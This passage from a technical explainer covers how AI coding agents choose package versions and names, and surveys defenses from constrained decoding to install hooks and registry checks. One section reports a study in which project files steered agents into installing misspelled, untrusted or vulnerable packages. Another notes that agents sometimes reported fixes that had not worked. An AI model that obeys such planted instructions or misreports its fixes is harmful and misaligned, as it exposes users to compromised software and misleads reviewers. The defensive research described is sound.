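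Much of the gain may come from discarding the versions the model remembers, regardless of what replaces them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on the tests when it wrote requirements files and mostly left versions out. Anchoring has a clearer advantage in security. It reduced GPT-5.4's exposure by much more than leaving versions out did, although the faulty list of latest releases exaggerated the difference.

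These tasks all involved new code. A safe version is harder to adopt in an existing project whose code calls the old interface, but information seems to help there too. In the VulnBump tests, the agent left far fewer packages vulnerable when it had a recommended version and a scanner.

### Does documentation help?

In the last PinTrace condition, the models also received function signatures, which list a function's name and the options it takes. A program extracted the signatures from the recommended version of each package and put the 20 most relevant ones in the prompt.

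This added little to anchoring alone. The share of tasks that passed their tests rose for four models and fell for six. The largest change was a drop from 46% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One problem was the search, which looked for signatures that shared words with the user's question. A question describes a goal rather than the functions that achieve it, so someone who asks how to retry a failed connection probably won't mention `allowed_methods`. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the new signatures sometimes conflicted with the interface a model had learned, and that the model couldn't resolve the conflict.

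A better time to search is after a call has failed, when the agent knows which function to look up and can read the documentation for the installed version. Documentation servers, which send reference pages to an agent on request, make this easier. But the agent still has to make the request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool in LibEvoBench.

Putting the information in the prompt avoids this problem, but then a program has to predict what the agent will need. The agent may also reject the information, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes did with correct version numbers.

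### Retrieving real package names

Retrieval can also give a model the names of real packages before it recommends any. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared retrieval with six other defenses, using eight small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and four programming languages. For retrieval, a program searched the registry on each request and added information about five packages to the prompt.

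On average, the invented share of package names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, the best result of any defense. Retrieval lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and in 19 of them it beat every other defense. (The study's abstract gives 18 combinations, which doesn't match its full results.)

The exception was JavaScript, where retrieval made seven of the eight models worse and the average rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm index or the search settings. A model can evidently still add invented names when the prompt contains real ones.

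Two of the other defenses, self-refinement and greedy decoding, each lowered the average to 25.6%. In self-refinement, the model checks and revises its own answer. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of sampling from several. The remaining four defenses are more complicated ways of choosing tokens, and three of them did not lower the average at all.

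#### Are the remaining suggestions useful?

A defense can reduce invented package names just by making the model suggest fewer packages, so the researchers also scored usefulness by comparing each answer with a reference list of real packages related to the task.

Suppose a model names four packages, the reference list has five, and two appear in both. Precision is the useful share of the answer, 2/4 or 0.5. Recall is the share of the list that the model found, 2/5 or 0.4. The score combines them:

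2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44

An empty answer scores zero, even though it contains no invented names.

Greedy decoding had the highest usefulness score and requires no extra work, so it is a sensible default for small models. The ranking appears to leave out retrieval, so it is unclear how useful the suggested packages were when retrieval reduced the share of invented ones. The score also does not account for a package's age, so an abandoned package such as PyPDF2 could count as a good suggestion if its description fits the task.

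#### When the request contains a false name

In another test, the request included an instruction to install a nonexistent package, as faulty documentation might. The share of invented packages rose sharply. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, it reached 77% in Python, and retrieval reduced it to 11%.

That was the best result in the test. In 28 of the 32 combinations, more than 40% of the names were still invented with retrieval. Methods that only change how a model chooses tokens did worse because they don't check whether a package exists. A false name in the prompt makes that name more likely in the answer.

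### Blocking invented names as the model writes

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can rule out invented package names in installation commands. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running the model picks one. Once `pip install` appears in the output, PackMonitor blocks every token that could not lead to a name on a list of real packages.

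The researchers' example is `google-protobuf`, an invented name for a package that handles a Google data format. The real package is called `protobuf`, but Python code imports it as `google.protobuf`, which probably explains the mistake.

Suppose the list contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`, and the model has already written `pip install google-`. The probabilities below are illustrative.

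| Next token | Probability before | Can it lead to a listed name? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `proto` | 70% | No | 0% |
| `auth` | 20% | Yes, `google-auth` | 67% |
| `cloud` | 10% | Yes, `google-cloud-storage` | 33% |

PackMonitor sets the probability of `proto` to zero and scales up the other two to total 100%. If the model then writes `cloud`, PackMonitor prevents it from ending the name there, because `google-cloud` is only the beginning of a listed name.

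In this example, the model names a real package but the wrong one, because it has already written `google-` and can no longer choose `protobuf`. The same error can happen with the full PyPI list, even though it offers many more ways to finish a name.

#### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues tested five open models with a list of 706,618 PyPI names. The share of package names that the models invented fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Each answer took 7% to 28% longer, an increase limited by preparing the list once and reusing it.

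The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, did not change. That is weak evidence that the substituted packages were suitable, since HumanEval tests whether models can write short functions, not installation commands. Liu and colleagues counted the recommended packages but did not check whether each one suited its task.

The guarantee also depends on the list. If an attacker registers an invented name, the next copy of the PyPI list will include it, and PackMonitor will allow it. Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload, so being on the list does not show that a package is safe. Keeping an older list would exclude the attacker's new package, but also legitimate new ones. A company could instead give PackMonitor its own list of approved packages.

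The researchers tested only chat answers with `pip install` commands, not requirements files or complete agent tasks. An agent that writes an invented name straight into a manifest would therefore escape the check. PackMonitor doesn't choose versions, so it would accept `requests` followed by any version number, including 2.31.0. It also needs control over the model's token probabilities, so someone who uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface can't add it without the provider's help.

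#### Forcing the replacement for an old call

The study that measured calls to deprecated functions in eight Python libraries also tested a similar intervention to replace them. When a model wrote a deprecated function from the study's list, a program deleted the call and everything after it, inserted the new function's name, and let the model continue.

With this method, six open models completed a call to the new function in 85% to 99.6% of cases, but the result exactly matched the original programmer's code in only 31% to 48%. Some of the differences may be harmless, but the models often wrote the wrong arguments or code that assumed the wrong output.

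With `torch.lstsq`, for example, inserting the new name could lead to the silent argument-order mistake described earlier.

The researchers also tried adding a comment naming the function to use instead. This worked in 97% of cases for GPT-3.5 but only 26% for the smallest model. GPT-3.5's high rate suggests that models can follow an instruction about old code if it names the replacement, whereas the instruction in PinTrace was only to avoid a problem.

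### Retraining against invented names

Unlike the methods described so far, retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so no extra program has to run afterward.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can make a model invent fewer package names but also make it much worse at coding. In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers without invented names. The share of DeepSeek Coder's package names that were invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But Liu and colleagues report that its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%.

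#### Unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove the invented names with less damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, works in a loop:

1. The model answers a set of programming requests.
2. A program looks up each package name in a saved copy of the PyPI index.
3. Training makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the answer close to what the model already writes.
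4. When a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it, and the loop continues.

For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. For a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped by about four points.

The test was easier than these figures suggest. The researchers trained the models on 20 requests and tested them on 40 others, but the 40 were rewordings of the same 20 tasks. The models had already been trained to name packages for every task in the test, so the results don't show how well the method works on new tasks.

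The training can also reinforce old names. In one example, the model first suggested two invented packages, `wsgi` and `asgi`, for a web framework. After training, it suggested `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. But `wsgiref` has been part of Python itself since 2006, and the separate package on PyPI is about as old. The program accepted `wsgiref` because it was in the index.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by registering a malicious package under an invented name before the researchers copy the index. The program would then treat the package as real, and the training would make the model more likely to recommend it. Before this kind of training, developers would need to check that the packages are trustworthy as well as real.

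#### Editing a small part of the model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from PackMonitor's, changed much less of the model in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They measured which parts of the model most affected its preference for invented package names over real ones, then used 50 requests to train an add-on for the top five parts. This took under two minutes on average, and the add-on was only 731 kilobytes.

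The researchers used requests for which more than half of a model's answers had contained invented names, so the starting rates are unusually high. The table shows the average share of invented names for three open models on requests not used for the edit.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| Writing `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
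| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

The edit worked best on the task it was trained for. It helped much less with code and installation commands, which are most of what coding agents write. It did little harm, changing HumanEval scores by less than 1.5 points.

Some of the other methods in the comparison had lower hallucination rates for a bad reason. For example, full fine-tuning reduced the share of Llama 3.1's `pip install` commands that named invented packages to zero, but the model also stopped naming real packages.

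Liu, Zhao and colleagues counted a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. This rule excludes names that attackers registered later, which the unlearning method might otherwise have treated as real. But it also counts legitimate packages first released after the cutoff as invented. Unlearning therefore makes a model more careful about names that could have appeared in its training data, without adding information about newer packages.

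Both methods deal only with names. A model that has stopped inventing packages may still choose a vulnerable version of a real one.

### Would newer training data solve the problem?

Training a model on more recent text can teach it about releases and advisories that an older model never saw, and newer models are more accurate about interfaces that have changed. But a later cutoff doesn't necessarily change which version a model writes by default. The Qwen models in PinTrace, for example, chose versions with similar release dates despite their different stated cutoffs.

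Developers could also rebalance the training data, for example by including fewer old manifests. In the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, further training moved the model's answers toward newer facts that it apparently already knew. Similar training might make a model prefer newer package versions, but it would not help with advisories published afterward, and developers would have to repeat it as packages changed.

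The effects of training may last longer if it teaches an agent to look things up, for example by running `uv add`. Developers could also train an agent to check a GitHub action's list of releases before writing a tag.

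## Which checks outside the model stop a bad package choice?

An ordinary program can check an agent's chosen package against a registry or an advisory database, regardless of what the model remembers. The program helps only if the choice passes through it, so its place in the agent's workflow matters.

Sharma and colleagues explain YUL, the guard in their tests, with an agent that is about to write this requirements.txt file:

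```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

The latest releases are NumPy 2.5.4 and pandas 3.0.6, so the first two entries are stale. The package `numpyfast` does not exist. A program could check these entries at four points.

| When the check runs | What may have run by then | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes the file | Nothing from the packages | YUL |
| Before installation | Nothing from the packages | Install-command hooks, wrappers, private mirrors |
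| At the pull request | Install scripts, the program and its tests | Advisory checks |
| After merging | All of these, and perhaps the live service | Update bots |

A check at the pull request can keep a malicious package off other people's machines, but the package may already have stolen passwords from the machine where the agent installed it. The timing of the check matters less for a package with a known flaw, because an attacker still has to exploit the flaw.

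### Before the file is written

YUL works in six steps:

1. The agent decides that it needs a package and tries to write the manifest.
2. The harness passes the new contents to YUL before saving them.
3. YUL looks up the latest release of each package in its registry.
4. If an entry excludes the latest release or names a package that doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and returns a message with corrections.
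5. The agent revises the file and tries again.
6. YUL repeats the check and lets the harness save the file once every entry passes.

In the example, the message includes instructions for the agent to use NumPy 2.5.4 and change the pandas range to `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`. For `numpyfast`, it includes only a warning that the name is probably invented and a request for a real package, because YUL can't determine which package the agent needed.

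YUL also checks package manager commands. It blocks an `npm install` command that names an old version, but allows one that names no version.

With YUL installed, Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first wrote a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). Many of these runs involved GitHub Actions. In the rest, YUL corrected the stale version in 10 of 13 runs for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek.

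The five failures had three causes. In two runs, DeepSeek distrusted the message. In one Maven run, Opus kept an older release for compatibility. In the other two, Opus listed an old version of a Rust package in a platform-specific section of the Cargo manifest, and YUL did not read that section.

#### Is it a guarantee?

Sharma and colleagues write that YUL guarantees that agents never use stale dependencies. That is too strong, even for the manifests it supports.

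The researchers could fix the Cargo problem because a Cargo manifest allows only a fixed set of ways to list a package. They can't do the same for setup.py, an older kind of Python manifest that is itself a program. In one run, DeepSeek added a package to the list with a line of Python code that YUL couldn't interpret. The researchers recommend formats that only list packages, such as pyproject.toml.

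The other three failures are harder to explain, because YUL checks every new attempt and should have kept blocking an agent that insisted on an old version. The paper doesn't say how these runs ended without the latest release. The agents may have edited the file with a general shell command, since the paper describes checks only on file writes and package manager commands.

Even when a manifest passes YUL's check, the package manager may install an older release from a range that YUL accepts. It also chooses the transitive packages, which YUL doesn't check.

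Always requiring the latest release can also be the wrong rule. During the axios attack, YUL could have directed agents to the malicious version. It would also accept the latest release of ecdsa, which has an unfixed flaw. If an attacker registered `numpyfast`, YUL would treat it as a real package.

The success rates don't show whether the projects worked afterward, because Sharma and colleagues counted only whether each run ended on the latest release. Without YUL, both agents usually chose an old Kotlin release for the project that had to run on Java 7. With YUL, DeepSeek ended on the latest release in all 22 of its stale Maven runs. Some of these changes may therefore have replaced a suitable version with an incompatible one. A more practical guard would let a person approve exceptions.

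YUL is still useful when it can read the manifest, especially for GitHub Actions, where the agents never looked up a tag themselves. It also works when the model follows a bad instruction. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, Claude tried to, but YUL blocked the edit.

### Before installation

An install-command hook runs when an agent tries to install a package, and it can block the installation before any of the package's code runs. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) built one after testing how agents respond to bad instructions in a project's own files. The agents received only an ordinary request to set up the project, while its files steered them towards misspelled packages, untrusted registries or versions with known flaws.

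The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness in June 2026. The agents avoided most of the misspelled package names, but most combinations installed packages from untrusted registries. In 270 runs involving a package version with a known vulnerability, no agent refused to install it. Claude Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 43 of its 60 runs, but only after installing the package.

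Changing only the harness could reverse the result. Opus 4.8 caught one attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a different attack in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI and in none of 10 in Claude Code. A team therefore can't assume that a model that catches an attack in one harness will catch it in another.

The hook is a Python program of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It blocks an installation if any of seven checks finds a problem:

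- **Similar name:** the name is a likely misspelling of a popular package.
- **Existence:** the package is not on PyPI.
- **Age:** the package's first release is less than 30 days old.
- **Source:** the command uses a registry that the hook doesn't trust.
- **Requirements files:** a file named in the command contains an untrusted source or a vulnerable version.
- **Settings:** the command changes pip's configuration in a way that could redirect the download.
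- **Known flaws:** OSV lists a flaw in the chosen version, and a later release fixes it.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios. The one it missed used an error message to recommend a real but unrelated package, which passed all seven checks. Every agent had refused that recommendation when tested without the hook, so the model and the hook each made up for failures in the other.

Bagmar and Saraf built the hook to catch these scenarios, so the result doesn't show how well the hook would handle new ones. In a limited test, the name and source checks raised false alarms on only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages, including `tomli`, whose name is one letter away from `toml`.

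The hook inspects only `pip install` and `uv pip install` commands. The agents in Sharma and colleagues' tests mostly added Python packages with `uv add`, which this hook would let through. It would also miss the old tags in GitHub Actions workflows, because no installation command is involved. The hook would also allow NumPy 1.26.4 if no advisory applied to that version.

#### Warnings that come after installation

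Some package managers report known flaws, but only after installing the package. Bagmar and Saraf had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of npm, PyPI and Cargo. npm printed a warning after every installation. Opus passed the warning on all 20 times, but GPT-5.5 did so only once. The Python and Rust tools printed no warning, and neither model mentioned a flaw in those packages.

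#### Wrappers that block malware

Install wrappers such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain run the package manager and block any package that a malware database lists. Sharma and colleagues point out that these tools accept any version, however old, that the database doesn't flag.

They also miss malware that nobody has reported. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detector that found 219 malicious PyPI packages missing from both OSV and Snyk's database. People and automated systems had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months.

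A wrapper could look for suspicious code instead of relying on a list, but it would have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a tool that flagged every install script raised 6,243 false alarms. Another tool required stronger evidence and detected only 14.77% of the cases in which malware misused these scripts.

#### Private mirrors

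A private mirror sits between a company's computers and the public registries, and serves only packages that meet the company's rules. The strictest kind serves only approved packages. It blocks a package name the agent made up, even if an attacker has registered that name, unless someone approves the attacker's package by mistake.

Someone has to keep the approved list current. If the newest NumPy release on the mirror is 1.26.4, an agent that requests the latest version will still get an old one. OpenSSF's article on software maintenance recommends a vetted source of packages, though its author's company sells that kind of service.

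*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company proxy that withholds new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days, the proxy refused 71 downloads. Those that Jurković checked were normal releases, so the rule blocked legitimate downloads even when there was no attack.

GitHub announced a similar service for npm in October 2026. The service can also block known malware and critical vulnerabilities, according to Zorz (2026) in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*. The rules apply to both people and agents, but only on computers that send npm requests through the firewall. An agent that can reach the public registry directly could bypass either service.

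### Limiting what a bad package can do

If a malicious package passes these checks, other measures can limit the damage.

#### Disabled install scripts

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project allows them. Of 6,420 malicious packages in the npm detector study, 72% used install scripts, and 21% had no malicious JavaScript outside them. The change doesn't stop malicious code in a package's ordinary files, which can still run when a program loads them.

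Some legitimate packages also need install scripts, for example to build part of their code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can approve these scripts with a command that records the decision in package.json. An agent that can run commands and edit that file could approve a script itself, so a team may want a hook that leaves this decision to a person.

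The npm change doesn't protect Python projects. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports that 94.4% of its newly found malicious packages attacked during installation. Developers can avoid running build scripts by telling pip to accept only ready-built packages, but this isn't the default.

#### Lockfiles

Many lockfiles store a hash of each package file, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the package manager can refuse to install the file. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, now rejects lockfile entries that have no hash.

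The hash doesn't help if the lockfile already records a malicious release.

PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker with a maintainer's credentials can't add a malicious file to an older version that people already trust. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) says that no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method.

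#### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. If it contains no passwords, a malicious install script has much less to steal. Some sandboxes can also restore files after a destructive command, but that doesn't help if the package has already sent a password to an attacker.

The manifest usually leaves the sandbox with the rest of the project. If it still lists the malicious package, a colleague may install the package on a machine without the sandbox's restrictions.

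### At the pull request

By the time an agent opens a pull request, it has often installed the packages and run the program's tests, but a check at that point can still stop a vulnerable version from reaching the main code.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent looks up new dependencies in GitHub's Advisory Database before it finishes a pull request. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) says the check is free and on by default, though a project's administrators can turn it off. In June 2026, GitHub extended the check to agents such as Claude and Codex when they work directly in a GitHub repository (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

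An agent on a developer's own computer doesn't get this check automatically. The team can instead require GitHub's dependency review to pass before anyone merges a pull request, as GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* recommends.

Singla and colleagues argue for screening the package versions that agents choose against security advisories. A check using the same advisory data could have flagged all 924 known-vulnerable versions that agents chose in their study, although many of the fixes required a major upgrade.

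When GitHub's check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. Agents in the VulnBump tests sometimes reported fixes that had not worked, so a second scan is worthwhile. An advisory check would still pass a NumPy pin that was outdated but had no reported vulnerabilities.

### After merging

Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate detect a stale entry only after it is in the project's repository. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which projects with such bots upgraded their packages 1.6 times as often as projects without them. The bots can also update GitHub Actions references.

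A proposed update has no effect until someone merges it. Teams often wait, and the old version may be running in a live service in the meantime. In the Linux Foundation survey, the two most common reasons for delaying a security fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and a lack of time (22%).

GitHub also lets users assign Dependabot's alerts to coding agents. The agent can change code that an upgrade would break, or go back to an older, safe version if the current one contains malware. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) warns that these fixes can be incomplete or introduce new problems.

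### When checks conflict

Separate checks can enforce incompatible rules. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a project where Dependabot created a lockfile containing a release only a few hours old. The project used pnpm 11, which by default waits a day before accepting a new release, so pnpm rejected the lockfile and the project's automated checks failed.

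YUL could conflict with a cooldown in the same way. Suppose NumPy 2.5.4 came out yesterday and the package manager enforces a seven-day delay. The package manager would reject a pin on 2.5.4, and YUL would reject a pin on any earlier release. The range `numpy>=2` would satisfy both, because it allows the latest release but lets the package manager install an older one.

A guard could avoid the conflict by suggesting the newest compatible release that has passed the cooldown and has no known flaw. This is close to version anchoring, except that a program would enforce the choice.

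### Which checks catch which problems?

The table compares the checks as their makers or the studies describe them. "New malware" means a malicious release that no database lists yet.

| Check | Stale version | Known CVE | Invented name | New malware | Deprecated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YUL | Yes, in manifests it can read | Only if the latest release fixes it | Until someone registers it | No | No |
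| Bagmar and Saraf's hook | No | Yes, if a fix exists | Until the package is 30 days old | Only in packages under 30 days old | No |
| Malware-blocking wrapper | No | No | Only if listed as malware | No | No |
| Advisory check on pull requests | No | Yes | Only if listed as malware | No | No |
| Update bot | Yes, after merging | Yes, after merging | No | No | No |
| Mirror with approved packages | Only if its owner removes old versions | Only if its owner screens for them | Yes | If its owner reviews or delays releases | No |
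| Lockfile | No | No | No | Keeps out later releases | No |
| Disabled install scripts | No | No | No | Stops code that runs at installation | No |
| Sandbox | No | No | No | Limits the damage | No |
| Tests and type checker | No | No | If the import fails | Rarely | Often |

None of the package checks examines how the agent's code uses a package. Tests and type checkers can find many outdated calls, though they miss some silent changes. These tools become more important when a guard forces an upgrade, because an agent that has to accept pandas 3, for example, may still write code for pandas 2.

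### What is on by default?

In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf found no automatic check of package names, sources or versions in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot CLI or Cursor. Claude Code and OpenCode let users add one through a hook or plugin.

Package managers and registries now provide more protection. Nesbitt's September 2026 survey and Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, describe several of the defaults below.

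| Tool or service | On by default | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocks install scripts and packages from Git or web addresses | Delay for new releases |
| npm registry | Scans new releases for malware | |
| pnpm 11 | Waits one day and blocks unapproved build scripts | Longer delay |
| uv | | Malware check |
| Composer 2.10 (PHP) | Blocks listed malware | |
| PyPI | Refuses new files for releases over 14 days old | |
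| Coding agents working on GitHub | Check new dependencies for known flaws | |
| Dependabot | Waits three days before routine updates | Malware alerts |
| GitHub's npm firewall | | All checks |

These defaults mainly address malware and known flaws. Only Dependabot's update proposals, which a project also has to set up, would catch an old version with no listed flaw.

GitHub also offers a tool that lets agents look up known flaws before committing code. A developer first has to enable the tool, and the agent runs it when asked to check for vulnerable dependencies (GitHub, 2026). An agent that isn't asked may never use it.
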